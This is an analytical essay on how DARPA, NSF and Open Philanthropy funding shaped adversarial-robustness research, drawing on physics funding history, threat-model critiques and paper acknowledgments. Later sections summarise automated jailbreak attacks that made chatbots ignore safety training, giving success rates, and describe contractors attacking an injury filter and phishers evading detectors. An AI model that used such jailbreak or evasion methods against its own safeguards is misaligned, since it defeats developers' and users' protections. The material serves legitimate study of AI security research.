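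Studies of other fields also suggest that funding influences what researchers study. *The Way We Ask for Money*, a 2018 article by Serrano Velarde, cites evidence that researchers in competitive funding systems tend to fit their agendas to the available programs and avoid risky projects. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers at one Danish university, one in specialized centers with private money and the other in an ordinary department that had lost out as the funding system changed. It found that scientists felt considerable pressure to adapt their research as competition increased and money became concentrated on fewer specialties.

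It is unclear how far these findings apply to adversarial robustness. According to *The art of getting funded*, the results from physics should carry over to other fields that need a lot of resources. But while an experimental physicist may be unable to run an experiment without a grant, a student with a few graphics processors could do much of the early robustness research on small image classifiers. Robustness researchers may therefore have had more freedom to ignore a funder's wishes, though less if they wanted to train large models or needed a grant to pay the student.

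Researchers can more easily promise one emphasis and deliver another with NSF funding than with DARPA funding, because DARPA supervises its teams much more closely after the award.

In *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) groups these responses into four kinds. Scientists may try to change the funding environment, adopt strategies for getting money, adopt strategies for using it, or change the content of their research. Relabeling is a way of getting money, but Laudel finds that all four kinds of response affect the research, so a scientist who means to change only the wording may end up changing the research too.

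### The earlier argument over physics

Historians have debated similar questions about American physics since the 1980s. The Second World War convinced the US government that national security depended on science, and it funded research accordingly. In a lecture at MIT, the historian David Kaiser (2020) presented figures compiled by Paul Forman, another historian. The US budget for basic research in physics grew by a factor of 25 over about 15 years, starting just before the war. Defense-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic basic research in physics in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created NSF as a civilian alternative in 1950. These percentages count the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons, as defense-related.

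Forman argued that military money had radically changed physics. According to a summary in La Vie des idées (2022), a French review site, he thought physicists had turned from trying to understand the laws of nature to producing technical feats and gadgets. Daniel Kevles replied that physicists had kept control of their intellectual program throughout the Cold War.

The two historians disagreed more about who chose the research questions than about the facts. In the abstract of *Cold war and hot physics*, Kevles writes that defense agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957 and that physics became part of the research network of national security. But he also writes that physics flourished and became more diverse, with growth in particle physics as well as in fields directly related to defense, such as microelectronics.

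According to *Properties and Phenomena* (Weisel 2008), a history of plasma physics, Forman also argued that physicists fell prey to an illusion. They thought they were doing pure science, although its military origins severely limited what they could study and publish. Widder and colleagues make a similar point about the label "basic research". This means that a scientist's sincere report of being free does not settle whether they were.

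To decide whether military money distorted physics, historians would have to know how physics would have developed without it. When 98% of the money comes from one kind of source, there are hardly any physicists without that funding to compare against. Several later contributions therefore looked at individual people or particular fields.

*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) examines the career of Marlan Scully, a physicist in quantum optics, one of the fields used as evidence for distortion. Scully worked on military devices while doing extensive research on the foundations of physics, and each kind of work contributed to the other. This is evidence against a simple version of Forman's claim, but it doesn't quite fit relabeling either, because Scully did two kinds of work rather than one kind under two names.

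Naomi Oreskes found a stronger influence in oceanography. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), she asked whether the US Navy's patronage had affected the content of the science, and her short answer was yes, according to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the book. The website of Harvard's Department of the History of Science describes the money as "both enabling and constricting". The funding produced important knowledge about the ocean but also left lasting areas of ignorance.

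This suggests also looking for a funder's influence in the questions that nobody studied. Interviews with grantees are unlikely to reveal these questions, because the grantees may never have considered them.

Robustness researchers have had more choice of funders than the physicists of 1954, so anyone who disliked one funder's purpose could apply to another. They have also faced less secrecy. The US government classified magnetic fusion research from 1951 to 1958, whereas DARPA expected academics to publish most of their GARD research. Forman's conclusions could therefore be right about physics and still exaggerate the effect of defense money on robustness research.

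### Selection

Roger Geiger, a historian of universities, thought that Forman and others had exaggerated the harm done by military patrons. According to Weisel, Geiger wrote that for much of the postwar period "the interests of patrons and those of scientists largely coincided". The military was willing to pay for much fundamental research, and many academics were content to do it under defense contracts.

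Geiger's view suggests a third possibility, the selection account, in which grantees share the funder's purpose because the funder picked researchers who already held it. These researchers don't have to change their minds or disguise their work.

Researchers also choose funders. Widder and colleagues cite the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who has explained in print why he does not take military money. If enough researchers with such objections never apply, the applicants will be friendlier to the military than their field as a whole, even if program managers ignore their opinions.

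Grimpe found that scientists specialize in certain grants, as one would expect if researchers and funders sort themselves into compatible pairs. The finding is weaker evidence that they sort by purpose, since scientists may also return to the same funder because they know its forms or because it pays for the equipment they need.

Selection is easy to mistake for enlistment. Suppose that 30 of 100 robustness researchers worry about catastrophic risk, and a funder with the same worry supports 20 of the 100. If it picks 15 worried researchers and five others, a later survey will show that 75% of its grantees share its concern. If it picks at random, about six of the 20 will be worried at the start, and if nine others then change their minds, the survey will also show 75%. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the grantees thought before they got the money.

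Papers and talks from before a grant can substitute for the missing survey. When Open Philanthropy gave Adam Gleave a fellowship in 2022, his research program already included both robustness and alignment, which looks like selection. Selection would be a much less plausible explanation if a researcher had never mentioned advanced AI before a grant and wrote about it regularly afterward.

Funders can also influence who enters a field. Kaiser points out that the number of new physics PhDs grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined, which he attributes to deliberate policies and incentives. This can happen without professors changing their views, because their grants pay for new students, who learn the field's priorities from the projects available to them. Some of Open Philanthropy's robustness money went to graduate students, so a study limited to the professors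 named on the grants could miss much of the money's effect.

### Telling the accounts apart

Existing research on science funding gives limited help in choosing among the three accounts. Laudel and Gläser (2014) call knowledge of how institutions affect the content of research "rather thin and scattered". They note that any attempt to change what scientists study can work only by influencing which problems the scientists themselves choose. *Why Funding?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, says theoretical insights into the link between funding and research are "few and far between".

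Different accounts can also be true of different funders. Given how each awards and supervises its money, enlistment seems most likely at DARPA, relabeling at NSF and selection at Open Philanthropy. Selection for Open Philanthropy's purpose should be weaker in SLES, because NSF chose the grantees.

Periods of scarce funding are especially informative, because researchers then have less reason to please the funder. Plasma physics went through one in the 1960s, when American fusion research suffered technical setbacks and sluggish funding. Budgets then rose from about 1970 to 1982. Weisel compared what plasma physicists said in public, and how their careers fared, in the two periods.

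During the 1970s boom, the push to produce fusion power narrowed the physicists' idea of basic plasma physics, and other plasma research tended to suffer. Relabeling could explain a change in what the physicists said, but not the damage to other research. They did not abandon basic research, but Weisel found that work toward fusion power often defined its frontier. He concluded that Geiger was partly right, but that historians still need to trace how patrons change a field's idea of basic science.

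A similar test is harder to run on robustness research. GARD ended just as the whole field was turning its attention to language models, so a grantee who stopped working on image classifiers in 2024 may have been responding to that shift rather than to the loss of funding. A comparison with researchers who had no GARD funding would help to separate the two explanations.

Academics had studied adversarial examples for years before DARPA announced GARD, so the subject's appearance in both their papers and the agency's calls doesn't show that DARPA introduced it. Widder and colleagues' account of enlistment as mutual also allows for researchers influencing the agency. The useful evidence is what individual researchers did before and after they applied for funding.

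The table sets out what each account predicts in its simplest form.

| | Enlistment | Relabeling | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Researchers take up the funder's problems after they begin to apply for its money | The funder's terms appear when money is available, but the research does not change course | Researchers were working on the funder's problems, for similar reasons, before they applied |
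| **Research content** | Grantees' questions, data and threat models move toward the funder's | Projects for different funders are much the same apart from how researchers describe them | Grantees' work differs from that of other researchers, but it already did before the grant |
| **Private belief** | Grantees come to think the funder's problems are important, even if they see their own work as separate from its mission | Grantees give other reasons for their work when no funder or reviewer is listening | Grantees shared the funder's purpose beforehand and still do |
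| **Behavior once the money stops** | Grantees keep working on the funder's problems, at least for a while | Grantees drop the funder's terms and continue the same research if someone else will pay | Grantees look for other money to pursue the same purpose |

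## Whether the funders' purposes changed the research

Researchers were calling adversarial examples a security problem years before DARPA announced GARD, so the program cannot have given them that purpose, but it could still have changed what they did. Their introductions are weak evidence of such a change, because authors can adjust the wording to suit a reader. Their threat models are better evidence, because they determine which experiments researchers run. For most of a decade, researchers designed the majority of their defenses against an imagined attacker with no clear counterpart in the real world.

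### The security purpose before GARD

The field's first adversaries were spammers. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming told a conference at MIT how a learning program could work out which extra words would get a spam message past a filter that also learned. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) cites other early studies of attacks on learning systems from 2004 and 2005. By 2006 researchers were asking whether machine learning could be secure at all. They had good reason to regard this as security research, because spammers were rewriting their messages to get past filters.

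Two groups found an efficient way to fool neural networks in 2013. Battista Biggio's group worked in computer security, while Christian Szegedy's group had noticed that neural networks would change their label for an image after a change that nobody could see. According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, much of the later work grew out of the Szegedy group's observation, which had no security motivation. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy then proposed measuring errors under changes of up to a fixed size. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, describe this as a "toy problem" that its inventors chose because it was easy to evaluate and because they hoped a solution would carry over to other problems.

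As the toy problem became popular, researchers again cited security as a purpose. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had listed well over fifty recent papers that used roughly the same small-change rules. Many of these papers gave security as their reason, and one called small changes a "major security concern in real-world applications". But most of this work had developed without close ties to the older research on spam and malware.

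DARPA's GARD program followed seven months later. In its notice of a briefing for applicants that February, DARPA (2019) called adversarial AI a growing concern for "defense and commercial communities". The solicitation described the field much as the academics did, as a contest over imperceptible changes to inputs. Most of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants came later, in 2020 and 2021.

The military had funded this research before GARD. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored two influential papers that Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues published in 2016, and one co-author worked for the laboratory. By then, NSF's cybersecurity program was also funding work on hardening classifiers. These earlier funders may have encouraged researchers to think about security, but the Army's money did not make the research sound military. Gilmer and colleagues mention two examples from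 one of the Army-funded papers, and both are civilian: a car with a slightly altered body, and a check that a machine misreads as being for a larger sum.

Academics described adversarial robustness in security terms before DARPA took up the problem and offered them money for it through GARD. This counts against the simplest enlistment account, in which GARD taught academics to think about enemies, and fits Widder and colleagues' view that academics also influence the military. It does not clearly support relabeling either, although researchers may have used the language of security to please other funders or conference reviewers.

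### Rules without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, but could not find a compelling case. They found attackers with other limits and grouped them by what each could submit.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
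| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that does not look or sound suspicious | A voicemail that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

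People who watch an illegal stream of a boxing match want the attacker to succeed and do not mind a cropped picture, so the attacker is not limited to small changes. The stop sign, researchers' favorite example, does not fit that limit either, since an attacker can knock the sign over. Catherine Olsson, whom Gilmer and colleagues thank for comments, made much the same argument the following year.

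A defense designed for the small-change rules can even help other attackers. Many such defenses make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and an attacker can submit ordinary images and wait for a mistake. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 87% but raises accuracy under small-change attacks from 0% to 40%. The patient attacker now succeeds with 13% of images instead of 5%. If *a* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker who follows the small-change rules, the defense reduces the total number of errors only when

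$$40a > 8(1-a)$$

which means that such attackers must supply more than a sixth of all inputs. For one published defense, Gilmer and colleagues report a break-even share of 7.1%.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about part of this argument. He thought security depended less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker could easily find and repeat one. A rare error that works every time is more useful to an attacker than a common one that nobody can predict. But he agreed that researchers should base the trade-off on the conditions in which people will use the model.

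Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which had kept more than 89% accuracy under the small-change rules. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. Half the time, they caused an error within six tries, without needing to know anything about the network's internal workings.

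People with access to commercial systems reached similar conclusions. Evtimov, who had helped design the sticker attack on stop signs, later joined a Microsoft team with full access to machine learning systems used by millions of people. Evtimov and colleagues found that simple attacks were more likely than computed ones and just as hard to stop. The weakness was often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate did not fix it. The researchers name no products and give no attack counts, so their report is hard to check.

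In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which criminals design to look like a company's web page so they can steal passwords. The detector compares logos and other parts of a page's appearance. In July 2022 it was unsure about 9,174 pages, and two of the researchers went through about half of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool it. The criminals had blurred or cropped logos, left out company names or misspelled words such as "password", none of which requires calculating which pixels to change.

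Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure how the criminals made the pages. They also searched only among pages the detector was unsure about, so their sample excluded any page that had fooled it completely, including any made with a perfect computed attack. Most phishers want quick profits, whereas GARD's managers worried about hostile states that might spend far more on an attack.

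A second case came from Facebook, where a spammer must get past four layers of defense. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behavior. Only the fourth relies mainly on the kind of content classifier that academics usually attack. Blocked spammers often cannot tell which layer stopped them, so the common laboratory method of submitting an image, reading the score and adjusting the image may not work.

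### Why the rules survived

If security needs had guided the research, it should have moved toward these simpler and more realistic attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images in their tests, and only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. More than a quarter did not mention costs, although cost usually determines whether a criminal attempts an attack. The reviewers saw some improvement, including more papers in which the attacker targets another part of the system instead of the model.

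Convenience probably explains much of this. With a public set of images and a fixed limit on changes to them, any research group can attack or defend a model and compare one number with everyone else's. Testing a phishing detector requires a company's cooperation, and the result may not apply to the next detector. Gilmer and colleagues thought the large number of papers showed how much clear, measurable rules encourage further research.

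In the GARD solicitation, DARPA complained that researchers often evaluated robustness with "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security" and often made the unrealistic assumption that attackers had unlimited computing resources. DARPA planned more realistic scenarios for GARD, but the program used only published attacks, so it depended on the rest of the field to supply suitable ones.

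GARD therefore probably changed the work of its own teams more than it changed the field. Many papers cited security but kept the rules that limited attacks to small changes. Researchers may have just relabeled their existing work as security research, or they may have sincerely believed that small changes were the right place to start on security.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues defend that belief in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), where ℓp refers to a family of ways to measure the size of a change. They accept that real attackers do not limit themselves to small changes, but argue that a model must at least resist small changes to be used where security matters. They add that methods developed for small changes help with larger ones. For example, researchers can limit the angle by which an attacker rotates an image, even though a rotation may change nearly every pixel.

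They also defend the size limit because it makes proof possible. Nobody can write down exactly which changes leave an image's meaning intact. Researchers could use a second model to judge, but an attacker might fool both. With a numerical limit, a program can sometimes certify that no permitted change will alter the model's label, including changes from attacks nobody has invented yet.

One method compares two numbers. Let Δ be the lead of the winning label's score over its nearest rival, and let *K* be the most that this lead can shrink when the input moves by one unit of distance. An attacker must then move the input at least

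$$r = \frac{\Delta}{K}$$

to change the label. If the lead is 6 and *K* is 12, no change smaller than 0.5 can succeed. The difficulty is finding *K* for a large network. Programs usually estimate it for each layer and multiply the results, so errors build up quickly. If the estimate for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too high, the product is nearly 58 times too high, and the guaranteed distance shrinks by the same factor.

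Such methods had improved considerably by 2023. On one standard set of small photographs, the share of images that a model could label correctly with a guarantee had risen by more than half within a few years. But Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact of this research was still unclear, that companies were willing to use vulnerable models, and that few had adopted certified defenses. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that the best solutions to the small-change problem did not seem to help against other attacks. Mangal and colleagues disagree, citing later studies in which those solutions did help.

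The later studies weaken Gilmer and colleagues' argument, but they still do not identify a realistic attacker. Meeting a minimum requirement is useful only if researchers then move on to harder ones, and the review of conference papers suggests that few had done so by 2021.

Two years later, some of the field's leading researchers were more pessimistic. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that even the problem of small changes to inputs remained largely unsolved. Attention had meanwhile moved to language models, for which researchers usually let an attacker type anything. They could no longer define an attack by the size of the change, and they often had to judge case by case whether an answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress.

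The move to language models led much of the field to drop its limit on the size of changes to inputs. This change owed more to the technology than to any funder. Gilmer and colleagues had objected to the limit in 2018 and DARPA had complained about simplistic tests in 2019, but many researchers kept using the limit until they had popular products to attack. Some of the researchers Rando and colleagues were answering saw the new difficulties as a sign of progress, because the field was finally working on real security problems.

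DARPA also moved toward whole systems. In SABER, it accepts attacks on the software around a model. Evtimov and colleagues had recommended something similar, though DARPA may have reached the idea independently.

Rando and colleagues asked researchers to state in each paper whether they were studying real security weaknesses or trying to advance scientific understanding. They considered both purposes valid but thought reviewers should judge the two kinds of paper differently. They still had to ask for this in 2025, which suggests that many papers had left their purpose vague. They did not list catastrophic risk as a purpose, although one of the four authors, Florian Tramèr, had been part of the Stanford project that Open Philanthropy supported for the sake of AI safety.

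### Three proposals under different rules

Funders can also change a field without changing anyone's mind, simply by paying for some projects and turning down others. Consider three invented proposals:

- **Stickers:** a defense that lets a car read a stop sign correctly after someone has covered it with stickers designed to fool the car.
- **Fog:** a classifier that continues to work in thicker fog than any in its training data.
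- **Wrong goal:** a method for detecting that a delivery robot has learned to get parcels marked as delivered instead of delivering them.

The table shows each funder's likely answer. Open Philanthropy described its robustness grants only briefly, so its column is inferred from the grants it made.

| Proposal | GARD (2019) | SLES (2023) | Open Philanthropy's robustness grants | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call |
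|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Yes | No | Probably | Weak fit |
| Fog | No | Yes | Possibly | Weak fit |
| Wrong goal | No | Yes | Unclear | Strong fit |

The sticker defense is almost a model GARD project, but SLES would have rejected it because NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries.

The two answers are reversed for the fog project. NSF's examples of safety included "safe generalization in unseen domains", which fits the project well. But if the applicants only added foggy photographs to the training data and reported higher accuracy, reviewers might apply NSF's rule against projects that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. A stronger proposal would state how thick the fog could be before the car became unsafe, and how the car would detect that limit.

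GARD did not cover natural fog, because nobody produces it to deceive. An enemy's smokescreen might have qualified as a physical attack, but only if someone had already published an attack of that kind.

The robot with the wrong goal also falls outside GARD, because nobody has tampered with its inputs. The case closely matches NSF's interest in unintended objectives under SLES. The applicants would have trouble proving that their detector worked, since nobody can observe a goal directly. They could train some robots to have a known wrong goal and others to have the right one, then test whether the detector could tell them apart.

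Open Philanthropy's priorities changed over time. Its earlier grants funded specialists in attacks on image classifiers, so the sticker defense would have suited those grants. One of them also covered data unlike the training data, which could include images of signs in fog. By 2025, Open Philanthropy preferred to fund research on competent violations, which do not include misreading a sign because of stickers or fog.

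The two government programs divided robustness by the cause of the failure, although the same weakness in a classifier could produce errors with both stickers and fog. A researcher who wanted to study that weakness could apply to both programs but would need different experiments for each.

Suppose the applicants with the sticker defense applied for SLES money by calling the stickers graffiti. To justify that label, they would have to change the research. For GARD, they would compute the most harmful stickers and measure accuracy against them. For SLES, they would have to collect or simulate the graffiti found on real signs and estimate how often it causes an error. A low average error rate on ordinary graffiti would not show that the defense could resist the worst stickers.

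The rules cannot show how many applicants changed their plans. As the selection account predicts, researchers already working on stickers could have applied to DARPA, and those already working on fog to NSF. The rules would then have affected which projects got money but not what researchers wanted to study.

### A study designed around catastrophe

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an experiment that had this purpose from the start. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial training could keep a model from failing even once in a setting where one failure could be a disaster. They could not safely study a real disaster, so they chose a harmless substitute. A language model was given three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured.

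The story generator had no restrictions on what it could suggest. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each suggestion was to involve an injury, and the system discarded those with high scores. A "catastrophic failure" meant that the classifier had passed a suggestion involving an injury. The researchers assumed that people could check examples reliably during training but that checking every sentence would be impractical once the system was in use.

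They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled examples, most of them derived from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to the training data:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier would miss.
2. Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased the contractors' attacks.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

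The researchers set the final filter to discard any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it rejected roughly a quarter of harmless examples. This did little damage to the stories, because the generator could produce new sentences until one passed. Human judges liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After |
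|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure but made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where even a random test of about 100,000 examples was too small to distinguish one very reliable classifier from another. Doubling the time is useful to a company that wants to discourage attackers, but it is not nearly enough for a system that must never fail, since a contractor with the tool could still cause a failure in less than half an hour. Members of the research team also used the tool to create more blatant injuries than the contractors had, so the times depend partly on who was attacking.

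The study differed from most security papers in its threat model. Ziegler and colleagues put no limit on the size of a change, because any story that led to a missed injury counted as a failure. The contractors searched for failures that might otherwise come from an attacker, unfamiliar data or bad luck, and did not represent a particular enemy. Mądry and colleagues' training method had the same basic structure, but their attacker searched a small region around each image, which a program could do. In Redwood's study, people had to judge whether each new story contained an injury.

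Concern about catastrophe does not explain all of these differences. Ziegler and colleagues compare their method to earlier work in which people wrote attacks against a filter for offensive language, so researchers with more ordinary concerns had already used a similar design. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues called for less restricted attackers for security reasons. That same year, a group that included Olsson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a contest with unrestricted adversarial examples, and Christiano later suggested the Redwood project. Security and the prevention of catastrophe both gave researchers reasons to abandon the rules that limited attackers to small changes.

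The concern with catastrophe is easier to see in the rate of false alarms the researchers accepted. Redwood let its filter reject a quarter of acceptable sentences, a rate that would make a spam filter useless, because it considered a missed injury much worse and because the generator could always produce another sentence.

Redwood paid for the study but depended largely on outside donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy, which gave it about $9.4 million in 2021. The funder and the researchers shared a concern with catastrophic risk, which fits the selection account. The experiment is good evidence that a funder's purpose can shape a study when the researchers share it, but much weaker evidence that mentioning AI safety on a grant page would have the same effect on a professor who had never worried about catastrophe.

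Ziegler and colleagues hoped that others would improve adversarial training until it could rule out catastrophic failures. That had not happened by 2025, when Open Philanthropy wrote that the method generalized poorly in language models. Rando and colleagues listed training on known attacks among several improvised defenses whose security nobody could measure properly. Redwood itself moved on to work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned.

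## What funded researchers wrote, said and did

Redwood's researchers shared their main funder's worry about catastrophe and designed a study around it. Academics who work on robustness often combine money from several funders with different purposes, and they name those funders at the end of each paper. These acknowledgments are good evidence of who paid, since funders usually require them, but they don't show what the researchers believed. The reasons researchers give in the paper itself are somewhat better evidence of their beliefs, especially when their funders wanted different things.

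### One paper, seven funders

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defenses from papers recently accepted at leading machine learning conferences. They used adaptive attacks, each designed to defeat a specific defense. Almost no researchers tested their own defenses this way in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the better tests had led to better defenses.

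They found that all thirteen defenses were much weaker than their inventors had reported, and that most added no robustness. One had looked so sound that they expected it to withstand their attacks, but they reduced its accuracy under attack from the reported 30% to 11%. The inventors of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

Tramèr and colleagues described their work as research on the security of machine learning. They followed the security field's custom of warning the affected people before publishing a weakness. But they did not believe that any product relied on the thirteen defenses they studied, all of which used the familiar limit on the size of changes to an input. They said they wanted to help other researchers test defenses properly and so build more robust models. They did not mention national defense or catastrophic risk.

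But they had seven funders, and they listed the money author by author, so readers can work out what much of it was for.

| Researcher | Funder | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | Open Philanthropy | Machine learning security, as a way to make advanced AI safer |
| Tramèr | NSF | Probably a center that studies the security of machine learning |
| Tramèr | Swiss National Science Foundation | Not stated |
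| Carlini | Google | Not stated (Google employed him) |
| Brendel | German research ministry | The Tübingen AI Center |
| Brendel | IARPA | Probably research on the brain |
| Mądry | NSF, two awards | One probably for adversarially robust machine learning, the other not stated |
| Mądry | DARPA | Program not named |

The entries marked "probably" rest on circumstantial evidence. Tramèr's adviser, Dan Boneh, was a member of the NSF-funded center, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Mądry's award fits the MIT project that ran from August 2018 to July 2021, according to CPS-VO.

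Brendel's IARPA money probably came from Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a program to study how the brain processes information. According to BCCN Tübingen's *Machine Intelligence From Cortical Networks (MICrONS)*, Matthias Bethge's group was part of a MICrONS consortium, and Brendel worked with Bethge. IARPA wrote in *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks* (2022) that it wanted to make automated pattern recognition as good as human analysts by "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain". The Tübingen center did mention robustness as one way in which the mammalian visual system differs from artificial networks, but IARPA's goal of learning from the brain was very different from stopping people from tampering with AI.

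The DARPA contract is harder to interpret because the paper gives only its number. If it belonged to GARD, the program's ban on developing new attacks would be hard to reconcile with a paper about designing attacks for particular defenses. Tramèr and colleagues might have answered that they used only well-known techniques, but they also argued that researchers must design each good attack by hand rather than automate it, which was a serious objection to GARD's reliance on published attacks.

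Open Philanthropy also gave grants to Brendel and Mądry, although the 2020 paper credits it only for its gift to Tramèr. Brendel, Mądry and another of its grantees, Dimitris Tsipras, had already worked with Carlini on the 2019 guide to testing defenses, which did not list preventing catastrophe among the reasons to study defenses. Open Philanthropy was therefore supporting people who already worked together and knew how to measure worst-case failure. It seems to have chosen them for their skill, and there is much weaker evidence that it chose them for their beliefs, as the selection account requires.

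### A privacy contract and an attack on chatbots

By 2023 some of the same researchers had turned to language models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Zico Kolter, asked whether a program could find ways to make chatbots ignore their safety training.

Attacks computed on freely available models often worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect. The researchers tried 388 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of several attacks worked. The success rate was 87% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-4 and 2% for Claude 2. The GPT models may have been more vulnerable partly because developers had trained one of the freely available models on ChatGPT's answers.

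The researchers used "alignment" narrowly, to mean stopping a model from producing harmful content, though they expected their results to apply to other alignment goals too. They wrote that the best defenses for image classifiers were "almost never used in practice" because they were slow, reduced accuracy and stopped only narrowly defined attacks. If defenses for language models proved just as impractical, developers might need to replace their whole approach instead of repairing models after training.

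The researchers thought publishing their paper would do little immediate harm, because people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks. They expected the danger to grow as language models began to take actions on their own. That expectation is closer to Open Philanthropy's reasoning than to GARD's, but most of the paper's sample requests concerned ordinary wrongdoing, such as fraud and hacking, so the paper fits a security purpose at least as well as a concern with catastrophe.

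The chatbot paper's acknowledgments credit DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory for one agreement, the Army for a second award and NSF for a third. Despite its defense funders, the DARPA agreement was for software assistants that help people manage their privacy, according to its final report, *Personalized Privacy Assistants for Big Data & the Internet of Things*, by Sadeh, Cranor and colleagues. Matt Fredrikson worked on both that report and the chatbot paper.

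The agreement's project code suggests that it belonged to Brandeis, a DARPA privacy program whose stated aims and rationale had little to do with chatbots that give criminal advice. In its 2015 announcement, DARPA said it wanted to protect private information without making it useless. The program manager, John Launchbury, argued that fear of losing privacy could stifle democracy and innovation.

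The dates are also odd, because Sadeh and colleagues' report covers work from October 2015 to December 2020, and the attack paper appeared more than two years later. The agreement may have continued after the report, or it may have paid for earlier work that the new paper drew on. Either way, DARPA's name in the paper probably does not mean that the agency asked for attacks on chatbots.

Counting acknowledgments can both overstate and understate military influence. Such a count would include the chatbot paper as defense research on adversarial attacks, although the one defense agreement whose purpose is clear was about something else. It would also miss influence that researchers have no reason to acknowledge, such as an idea they got from reading a call for proposals.

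The Center for AI Safety, whose director had promoted the SLES program to alignment researchers, provided much of the computing power. The first two authors, Andy Zou and Zifan Wang, also worked there. The paper's focus on alignment more likely came from their affiliation than from the computing power. They had already joined an organization concerned with catastrophic risk, so the case fits the selection account better than the enlistment account.

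### Three papers that credit GARD

GARD defined the problem narrowly, as one of deception, but three papers that acknowledge its support show how much freedom its academics had to depart from that definition.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), which Kolter co-authored, credits a GARD award called "Provably Robust Deep Learning". The paper is about models that do well on average but badly on some examples. This is a problem of fairness as well as reliability, and it doesn't involve an attacker altering anything.

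CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is a measure from finance. Here it means the average loss on the worst share α of examples. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share *e* of all examples, and each error counts as a loss of 1. Its average loss on the worst share is then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right)$$

If α is 10%, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of examples has a CVaR of 0.5, and one that is wrong on 10% has a CVaR of 1. The classifier with the fewest errors always has the lowest CVaR, or ties for it, so minimizing CVaR seems to achieve nothing more than ordinary training would.

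The researchers avoided this by choosing at random among several classifiers. If two classifiers are each wrong on a different 10% of examples, and a coin flip decides which one to use, the average error is still 10%. But no example is misclassified more than half the time, so the CVaR falls from 1 to 0.5. This spreads the errors more fairly among the people the system serves. It would do little against a determined attacker, who could keep submitting the same image until the system chose a classifier that got it wrong.

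The second paper is much closer to what DARPA had asked for. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) develops a cheaper way to guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer. In ordinary randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If that label wins with probability *p*, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the label is safe against any change smaller than

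$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 0.9, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64.

Classifying thousands of noisy copies of every image is slow, so the researchers ran the first part of the network once, added the noise to its output and repeated only the remaining steps. They designed the first part so that its output never changes by more than the image does. The guarantee therefore also applies to changes in the image.

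Besides GARD and NSF, the researchers thank Adobe, Capital One and JP Morgan for faculty fellowships. A bank could have its own reasons to want robust models, but this kind of guarantee does not depend on who the attacker is, so a bank and an army could use the same mathematics.

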